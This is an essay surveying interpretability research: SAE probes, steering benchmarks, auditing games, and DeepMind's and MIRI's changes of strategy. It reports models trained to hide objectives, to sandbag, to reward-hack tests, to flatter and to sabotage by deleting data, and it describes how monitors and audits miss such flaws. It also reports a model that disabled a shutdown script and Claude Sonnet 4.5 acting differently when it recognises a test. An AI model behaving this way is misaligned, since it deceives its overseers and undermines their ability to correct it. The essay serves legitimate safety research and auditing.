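In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Both kinds of probe used the whole prompt, not just its last word. The researchers gave the SAE probe the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the prompt, and gave the baseline the highest value of each activation. This did not treat the two probes equally, as a small example shows.

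Suppose each word has two activations, and a prompt is harmful only if both are high at the same word. One SAE feature adds the two activations. The harmful prompt below has one word with both activations at 3. The harmless prompt has two words, each with only one activation at 3.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the two words | (3, 3) and (0, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) |
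| Highest value of each activation | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Highest value of the SAE feature | 6 | 3 |
| Attention probe | 5.99 | 3 |

The baseline gets (3, 3) for both prompts and so cannot tell them apart, while the SAE feature separates them easily. A reader who saw only these two rows would conclude that SAEs are better. The last row is a stronger baseline, an *attention probe*, which combines the activations within each word before it combines the words:

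$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at word $t$, $v$ is the direction the probe detects, and $q$ determines how much weight each word gets. In the example, both $v$ and $q$ are (1, 1). The attention probe, which doesn't use an SAE, separates the prompts almost exactly as well as the SAE feature.

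Results on real data were similar. When every probe used only the last word, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use the whole prompt but the baseline could not, they won 19.6% of the time on a random sample of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% once the researchers added attention probes and allowed both SAE probes and baselines to use either the last word or the whole prompt.

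Kantamneni and colleagues could not confirm that this explains Anthropic's result, because they did not have its dataset, which may be one of the few on which SAEs really are better. But the example shows that a comparison is reliable only if someone has tried hard to make the baseline perform well. Several apparent SAE successes in their own study also disappeared when they improved the baseline.

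### Steering and AxBench

SAEs also seemed promising for steering, because each feature has a direction that a researcher can strengthen or weaken. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with the alternatives, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. All the concepts came from the written labels of SAE features, so each had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

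For methods that need training data, a language model wrote examples with the concept, at a total cost of less than one cent per concept. Another language model then rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but one with any rating of 0 scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing a concept into text that no longer makes sense.

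The table includes *LoRA*, a form of further training that needs relatively little compute, and *ReFT-r1*, a new method from the same researchers that learns one direction for both detection and steering. "Difference of averages" takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against the SAE at steering |
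|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested | – |

Asking the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, and the advantage grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE stayed below 0.2 on both. The SAE was closer to other simple directions. The difference-in-means direction beat it on only 58.7% of concepts, so much of prompting's lead over the SAE may come from the limits of steering with a single direction rather than from SAEs in particular.

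The detection results are less damaging than the first score suggests, because using training data to choose the feature raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that many labels were wrong but a suitable feature often existed. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels were part of the problem. The task was also fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914, probably because texts written to contain a concept tend to use obvious words. However, choosing features better did not improve steering.

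In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged that last result. They labelled SAE features with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They removed rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag and chose the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

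This is a real improvement, and it suggests that AxBench underestimated what the best SAE features can do. But the two results are not directly comparable. AxBench started with a concept and tested how well each method could produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and tested only the concepts that matched them best. A concept that someone needs may not be among those matches. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen considered SAE steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, better suited to checking what a feature does than to use in a product.

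### Finding what nobody thought to look for

All these comparisons start with a known concept, which may be where SAEs have the least to offer. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can reveal something nobody had thought to label. In the exchange about the DeepMind post, the researcher Tom McGrath argued that learning without labels is the only way to discover anything new. Nanda agreed that discovery remained promising, and the few practical successes he saw mostly involved discovery.

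Simpler methods sometimes make the same discoveries as SAEs. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best SAE features for telling them apart responded to full stops. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about writing style. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million pieces of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation marks. In an auditing game where SAEs had helped researchers find a hidden flaw, searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline.

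An SAE still has the advantage of separating patterns that a probe may combine into one direction. For example, if a dataset's positive examples are both longer and more formal, an SAE might show length and formality as two features. Whether this justifies the compute needed to train an SAE depends on how often a simpler search would miss one of the patterns, and none of these studies measured that.

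Marks thought that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He saw more value in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. He had worked on one such case, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and partly relies on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, researchers cannot tell from the labels whether a classifier has learned profession or gender. A researcher who can interpret the classifier's features can switch off those related to gender without new data.

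Marks acknowledged that even here, deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well. He took this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expected interpretability to be useful where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, since a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

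## Blind audits and use on released models

Comparisons on practical tasks usually start with a concept that researchers already want to detect. But someone checking a new model before release doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Auditing games recreate this situation by having one team train a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Success in a blind audit is stronger evidence than a demonstration. Researchers demonstrating a tool can choose which behaviour to present and search millions of features for one that fits it. In a blind audit, they have to give their answer before they learn the correct one, so their failures count too. The organisers can also give some teams access to the model's activations or training data, give others only its replies, and compare the results.

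### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its *reward model*, the automatic system that grades a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It then exploited others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

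Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used SAEs, conversations designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. Deeper access therefore seems to matter, but the game doesn't show that access to activations explains the three teams' success, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. With only one such team, skill or luck could also account for the result.

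People cannot play the same auditing game twice, so Anthropic built AI agents that could repeat it. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often stopped exploring after settling on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, an agent saw signs in an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with the model.

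Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic developed the agents on this same game, so their success rates may be lower on other models. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help a human auditor.

### Benchmarks with many hidden behaviours

A game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then gave the models weaker or stronger training not to confess.

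An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the version it was investigating. At the end of each investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
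| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's input and output text. Neither SAEs nor the *logit lens*, which translates activations from a middle layer into provisional predictions of the next word, helped much on any type of model. The most successful tools that use the model's internals were a form of steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

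The value of the internal tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The table compares the average success rate across the five internal tools with the rate for chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Difference with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
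| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped on the easiest models but made results worse on the hardest. Behavioural tools were also less effective on harder models. On the models in the last row, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the easiest type would have formed a much better opinion of interpretability, and nobody knows which type most resembles a future frontier model with a real flaw.

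The averages hide differences between cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because it could work out what to ask from features for AI governance and criticism of government. Supporters of SAEs have this kind of discovery in mind, but the agent succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

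Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people who claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. One likely reason is that the SAEs, oracles and logit lens read activations on 50 generic prompts, where a behaviour reserved for a few users may not show up. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of another.

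A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the auditor. One set of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tests. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Steering models towards honesty had the opposite problem, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

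A more capable agent might narrow the gap by making better use of the same clues, and the researchers expected further work on the tools to help. Even so, a tool's score when tested on its own is weak evidence of how many flaws it will help someone find.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reached a similar ranking with a different design. They trained models to use a secret and deny knowing it. One model played a guessing game about a hidden word, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. A small model then guessed the secret from a single exchange, with or without extra information.

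When the question asked for the secret directly, writing the start of the model's answer led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. The logit lens and SAEs also improved on the plain exchange in both settings, but by less. No method worked well for the hidden word. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from the logit lens and SAEs by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret at that point.

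The internal tools looked much better in an earlier draft of the same paper. For that draft, the researchers had trained two of the models only on data related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. The tools' advantage shrank once the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data. A flaw that arises during a long and varied training process may be even harder to read from activations, so these benchmarks probably don't understate how well internal tools work.

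The audits may also overstate how well the behavioural tools would work on released models. Ordinary users of a commercial model usually can't make it write the user's messages, so an outside auditor would need special access for this as well. Both sets of models learned their behaviour through brief extra training, and a more capable model might keep a secret more consistently.

### Audits in which some models are harmless

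Every model in *AuditBench* has something to find, and the agent faces no penalty for wrong guesses. A real auditor must also avoid flagging sound models, because developers will stop listening to an auditor who reports a problem every time.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned this into a game between teams from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team made five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd behaviours designed to look suspicious. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models.

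The team classified one model correctly. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging, mainly because it relied on transcripts and prompting, which made the harmless models' odd habits look like evidence. Linear probes for deception gave a correct signal for one sandbagger across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than the behavioural methods. But the probes also responded to some of the harmless habits, and the team found the probes' results hard to calibrate, so it did not know how far to trust them.

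The blue team had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. Training on just one correct worked example of a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, including the one the team had missed. Some harmless models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than a coin toss would get on average. This training may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, even without any explanation of the model's internals.

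After the game, the teams tried SAEs and other methods when they already knew the answers. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence that the blue team could have won by using them. The project involved only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, which is too small a sample to estimate error rates reliably.

Behavioural methods did much better against models that made no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's real pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to review the results. He identified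 all five models correctly without looking at activations.

The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Summaries of individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the agent lost that information when it combined thousands of them. A person found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious conversations. Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company, and this test supports that claim only for overt sabotage. Internal tools would be most valuable against concealed sabotage, which the experiment did not cover.

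### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Planted flaws give researchers an answer to check against, but they may not resemble real ones. The most important use of interpretability on a released model was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering the model away from recognising tests raised its measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

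Anthropic's researchers looked for changes inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the course of training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger. These features were active while the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how the researchers then steered the model with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and with directions from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario real and one that calls it fiction. The steered model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often.

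This result shows that the 0% was not a safe estimate of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it took the scenario to be real. The 8% is not its rate of misconduct in ordinary conversations, because the tests use extreme situations that rarely arise there and were chosen to provoke misconduct. The true rate in these tests could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, or lower, if the steering disturbed the model in other ways.

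The result also does not show that the model was only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Under every form of steering the researchers tried, the model behaved at least as well as earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that scores also improved on tests the model could not have told apart from real use. Recognising tests therefore seems to account for only part of the improvement.

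The method is also relevant to the dispute over ambitious interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credited the result to subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts, and said that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing. The SAE features deserve some credit, because they showed what had changed during training and the researchers also used them for steering. But the explanation was far from complete, and Anthropic did not yet understand the mechanism. The features accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model misbehaved on a given test, so they would not have reliably flagged misbehaviour in individual answers.

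### Later system cards

The finding changed how much weight Anthropic gave its tests, but the company still released the model and said it was very likely one of the most trustworthy yet. It also concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety checks before release.

Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card passage that Simon Willison quoted, the model often wrote that it was being tested, and the company no longer trusted the test suite to represent real situations. Anthropic based this decision about evidence on what the model wrote, so someone reading the transcripts could have made it without interpretability.

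Anthropic continued this work in 2026. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains analyses of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considered the trend worth watching closely. Researchers could not have learned about these representations from the model's answers alone, since a model may represent information that doesn't appear in its answers.

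For funders, these cases support only the claim that interpretability has helped a developer judge whether its tests can be trusted. A developer that learns a test is compromised still lacks the measurement the test was meant to provide. Anthropic itself wrote that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

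OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used SAEs to find features linked to problematic behaviour. That was a research experiment, so it is weak evidence about whether such features would affect a release. Google has put a simpler internal method into a product.

### Probes as monitors in products

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added probes to production deployments of Gemini, the company's main family of models. This is perhaps the clearest case of an activation-based method moving from research into routine use.

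Linear probes are appealing largely because they need little computation. If a layer produces 5,000 activations for each piece of text, a probe needs about 5,000 multiplications to score it. A model that uses 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion for the same piece, about 14 million times as many. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. A second language model that reads every conversation could need a substantial fraction of the original model's computation.

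Error rates are a harder problem, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 12 would be correct. Blocking every flagged prompt would annoy many innocent users. But a classifier that uses more compute could check the flagged prompts, which make up only about 0.1% of the traffic.

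Google DeepMind's ordinary probe had a near-perfect score on harmful prompts, but that score summarises performance over every possible threshold. An operator cannot tell from it how many false alarms a product would produce at the threshold they chose. The mix of prompts in real use also differs from that in a test set, and models may adapt to monitoring, so operators need to keep measuring a probe's error rate after they introduce it.

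Probes in products are good evidence that activations contain useful information and that a company can use it cheaply. They are much weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability in the fuller sense, because a probe can work even if no one can explain how the model computes its answer.

### The target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The target is useful because it has a date and concerns a practical result, although "reliably" and "most" are imprecise. A reasonable reading is that an audit based on a model's internals should find well over half of a varied set of serious flaws, including some nobody had thought to look for, and should rarely report flaws in a sound model.

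The published results in these games and system cards fall well short of that. In *AuditBench*, the best set of tools, which did not use activations, found the hidden behaviour in 58% of audits. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all the tools was 22.2%, and those that used the model's internals did worse than plain conversation. The sandbagging game is the more relevant test of false alarms, and the blue team there accused every harmless model. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, interpretability helped with a serious problem in a real model, but the model's remarks about being tested had already pointed to the problem.

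These results may understate what will be possible by the end of 2027. The *AuditBench* agent ran on a small model from 2025 and could write at most 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before giving its final guesses. Stronger agents could investigate for longer and make better sense of a confusing list of features. But they would also be better at asking questions and reading transcripts, so progress towards the target would support interpretability only if internal tools still helped an auditor who already had the best behavioural tools.

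## Research programmes that were continued, redirected or stopped

Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked heavily on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024, cut back in March 2025, and announced a wider change of strategy that December. The team publicly explained these decisions and described its mistakes, so its case shows in unusual detail how researchers respond to evidence about a method they have invested in. Researchers still disagree about whether the team drew the right conclusions.

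### Google DeepMind's work on SAEs

The team bet that SAEs might turn any activation into a form people can read, which would have made many other problems in interpretability much easier. Early evidence was encouraging, since the method ran on frontier models and new designs reduced its errors. But Nanda and colleagues later wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, they had learned little about whether the bet was right.

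Smith and colleagues changed their minds about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after several poor results. They were disheartened that ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, but did not think this alone justified a change of direction. Other groups had also reported poor results from SAEs on other probing tasks, on steering, and on making models forget chosen knowledge. Each failure was weak evidence, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But the team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat other methods.

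Several weak results can together provide stronger evidence. Suppose a major advance would beat simpler methods on half of the tasks researchers try, and a minor one on a tenth of them. A failure on one task is then 1.8 times as likely if the advance is minor (90% compared with 50%), and five independent failures are about 19 times as likely. The real evidence was weaker because several of the experiments used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same family of models, and one flaw in those SAEs could have caused more than one failure.

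In March 2025 the team made SAEs a lower priority but did not abandon them. It turned to comparing related models to find what training had changed, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason step by step. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws, or if the team found a particularly important and tractable direction. They still recommended SAEs for investigating unexplained behaviour. In the discussion *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda said it is very hard to conclude that a technique is not worth pursuing because someone might find a small change to the training objective that removes all the known problems, though he thought this fairly unlikely.

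About 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the decision. The harmful-intent experiment needed only a set of SAEs and about 9,000 labelled prompts, so the team could probably have run a simpler version much earlier. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged making significant tactical errors. They thought they would have progressed much faster if they had judged SAEs by *proxy tasks* instead of reconstruction error. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models, chosen because success on it would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

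They also admitted that they preferred sophisticated techniques. In 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from that concept, SAEs did not work better than ordinary steering.

### The change of goal in December 2025

In its December announcement, the team went beyond its decision about SAEs and gave up near-complete reverse engineering as a goal. Nanda had already changed his mind by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him. He no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. He now thought interpretability had a high chance of being moderately important, whereas he had once given it a low chance of being enormously important.

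A project Nanda described in that interview illustrates the new approach. A model solving maths problems learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Nanda suspected a real safety problem, while his manager thought the behaviour was uninteresting. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to complete its assigned task. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance stopped completely. The team ended the project there, having used no interpretability technique more complicated than reading and prompting. Nanda and colleagues later noted that another group had found that some coding models occasionally resisted even after this instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

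Nanda and colleagues argued that the useful applications of interpretability had all come from very incomplete understanding, while complete understanding still seemed far away. They accepted that pursuing complete understanding might still work with more time and investment. They said that in a strict sense they were perhaps giving up, but only on a method, and that they still aimed to make advanced AI go well. They also denied changing course to prove their usefulness to Google. Outsiders cannot verify this, though people with no connection to the company had already recommended a similar approach.

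The team kept working on interpretability, though its evidence may not have supported that choice. Marks argued that when a method that doesn't involve interpretability beats an SAE, people should become less confident in interpretability as a whole, because the result shows that the task did not require it. He counted ordinary probes among such methods, since a person can use one as a classifier without learning anything about the model. By contrast, evidence that SAEs reconstruct activations badly should lower confidence only in SAEs. The harmful-intent result is therefore some reason to move resources out of interpretability, not just to another part of it.

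Marks had to change his own views less, because he had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He wrote that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate account of a model probably had to change their views much more.

### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the AI Frontiers essay against mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He said he had deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, because he doubted it would work. He blamed interpretability's long dominance on the safety community's excessive deference to admired researchers.

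Some of the difficulties were known early. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 of the engineering effort a very large model would require. Work on Chinchilla in 2023 was slow, and by mid-2024 OpenAI had measured how much of GPT-4's ability its SAE lost. These results gave readers good reason to doubt that complete understanding was near.

But Nanda had also considered success unlikely, so the failure of the most ambitious plan did not contradict his earlier view. A bet with a 10% chance of success fails nine times out of ten, even when it is worth making. To show that the bet was a mistake, Hendrycks would need to show that the chance of success was too small for the possible benefit, or that the same people could have done something better.

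The more specific failure, that a linear probe beat an SAE at detecting harmful requests, was harder to predict. It surprised even the team that ran the experiment, and it does not follow from the general argument that models are too complex to explain. Critics could also have been too pessimistic. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that SAEs would be impractical on commercial models was wrong within a year.

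Leaving a field off a list in 2021 is better evidence of foresight than a claim made after the event, but it is only one judgement. To measure Hendrycks's accuracy, someone would have to check what happened to all the fields he included and excluded. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who studies language models at Stanford, argued that it is wiser to judge individual claims than to reject whole areas. He had seen neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning all go from unfashionable to central. His examples are all fields that recovered, so they do not show how often rejecting a field is the right decision.

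Hendrycks's complaint about dominance has more support. Smith and colleagues thought the community had probably invested somewhat too much in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability as a whole was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Both judgements are about how much effort the field put in, so people can accept them and still think that someone should have done this research.

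### Gao's case for continuing

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, defended the ambitious approach in an essay and argued that claims that it had failed were greatly exaggerated. As one argument, Gao compared two ways of finding a fault in software. A programmer can print a few values and guess from them what went wrong, or use a debugger, which shows the program's full state. Printing values takes many experiments and can mislead, while a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao expected the difference to matter most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may only be pretending to cooperate.

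Gao's other main argument, that complete understanding will outlast current models, depends on future systems being very different from current ones. Nanda and colleagues had already argued, when they announced their change of strategy, that anyone who expects this should be less enthusiastic about almost all experimental safety research, including much existing interpretability work. They expected that if dangerous systems arrive soon, those systems will resemble today's models. They accepted that topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant for years and across model designs, might be safer choices for people who disagree.

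The disagreement about measurement is more technical. Gao argued that the field can measure its progress and is nowhere near the limit of its best measures, on which every current method scores zero. These measures leave plenty of room for improvement, but they cannot show which of two methods is better when both score zero. Researchers therefore depend on weaker measures, and circuits that the model does not use have passed some of these. Gao also wanted the field to reward rigour more, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than older ones.

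As evidence of progress, Gao compared an older circuit, which completes sentences with "Mary", to circuits found in OpenAI's sparse models. The older circuit has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The newer circuits perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the newer models to be easy to interpret, but guessed that they could extend the technique to existing models.

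Gao thought the approach could teach researchers how to build something that works on a frontier model, even if the approach itself never does. A fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, might contain recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to interpret. This argument depends on mechanisms carrying over from one model to the next. Induction heads did carry over, but a change in training settings was enough to produce a different mechanism for modular addition. A funder could test the claim by checking whether patterns found in one model reduce the work needed to interpret the next.

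Potts also supported long-term investment in interpretability but was less impressed by its safety record, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other account of the model's internals to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural tests for now, but would fund interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, published later that year, comes close to the example he was missing, though it required only a partial understanding of the model.

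In practice the two sides disagree less than their essays suggest. The critic who told Gao that complete understanding was unattainable still wanted the field's portfolio to include most of the ambitious projects. Nanda and colleagues wanted reverse engineering to be one bet among many. Another reader was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing different approaches, as long as both kept publishing. Each team can then compare its progress with the other's, which provides evidence that neither could collect alone.

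### Ngo's objection to planning for impact

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chose its research. He argued that people who ask which work will have the most impact, or will be useful within ten years, turn away from the open-ended curiosity that often produces important discoveries. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory.

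Ngo worried that much of the safety field now aimed only at small reductions in risk, and that newer researchers might give up on understanding intelligence before they knew what they were giving up. He added that Nanda's team was not his main target, and that he considered its work more principled than some of the other work he was criticising.

One reader replied that many people sincerely expect gradual improvements to reduce the risk substantially, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI research that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began scaling up deep learning to get better scores. He conceded that it is easy to find examples that fit such a theory in hindsight.

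Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of Ngo's objection. They accepted that undirected science might produce the most valuable breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to pursue it, though they disagreed among themselves about how much. But they thought that more researchers were already following their curiosity than the results justified, and that it is easier to persevere with a great idea than to recognise one.

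Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's general claim because people remember them for having succeeded. A fair test would include researchers who followed their curiosity for just as long and found nothing. A more recent example is the Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey, which did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team explores interesting questions freely and uses practical tasks mainly to check the result at the end. The team's success suggests that curiosity and practical tests can work together, but Nanda and colleagues thought it was unusually good at such research and did not expect that most readers could copy it.

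### MIRI's search for new foundations

Ngo named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) among the few groups that had aimed at fundamental progress. Its main project from 2017 was more ambitious than anything in interpretability. Its researchers looked for new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start and would not depend on *gradient descent*, the gradual adjustment of weights that developers use to train almost all current models.

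MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders could not assess the early evidence. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". By this, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, meant that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky still had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

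MIRI's leaders concluded that they were moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before advanced AI. Their announcement did not cite any single experiment that had settled the matter. By this standard, a project can fail even if its theory is correct, because its method may succeed too late. The judgement also depends on a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive, so someone who expected them 20 years later than MIRI's leaders did could have seen the same results and continued.

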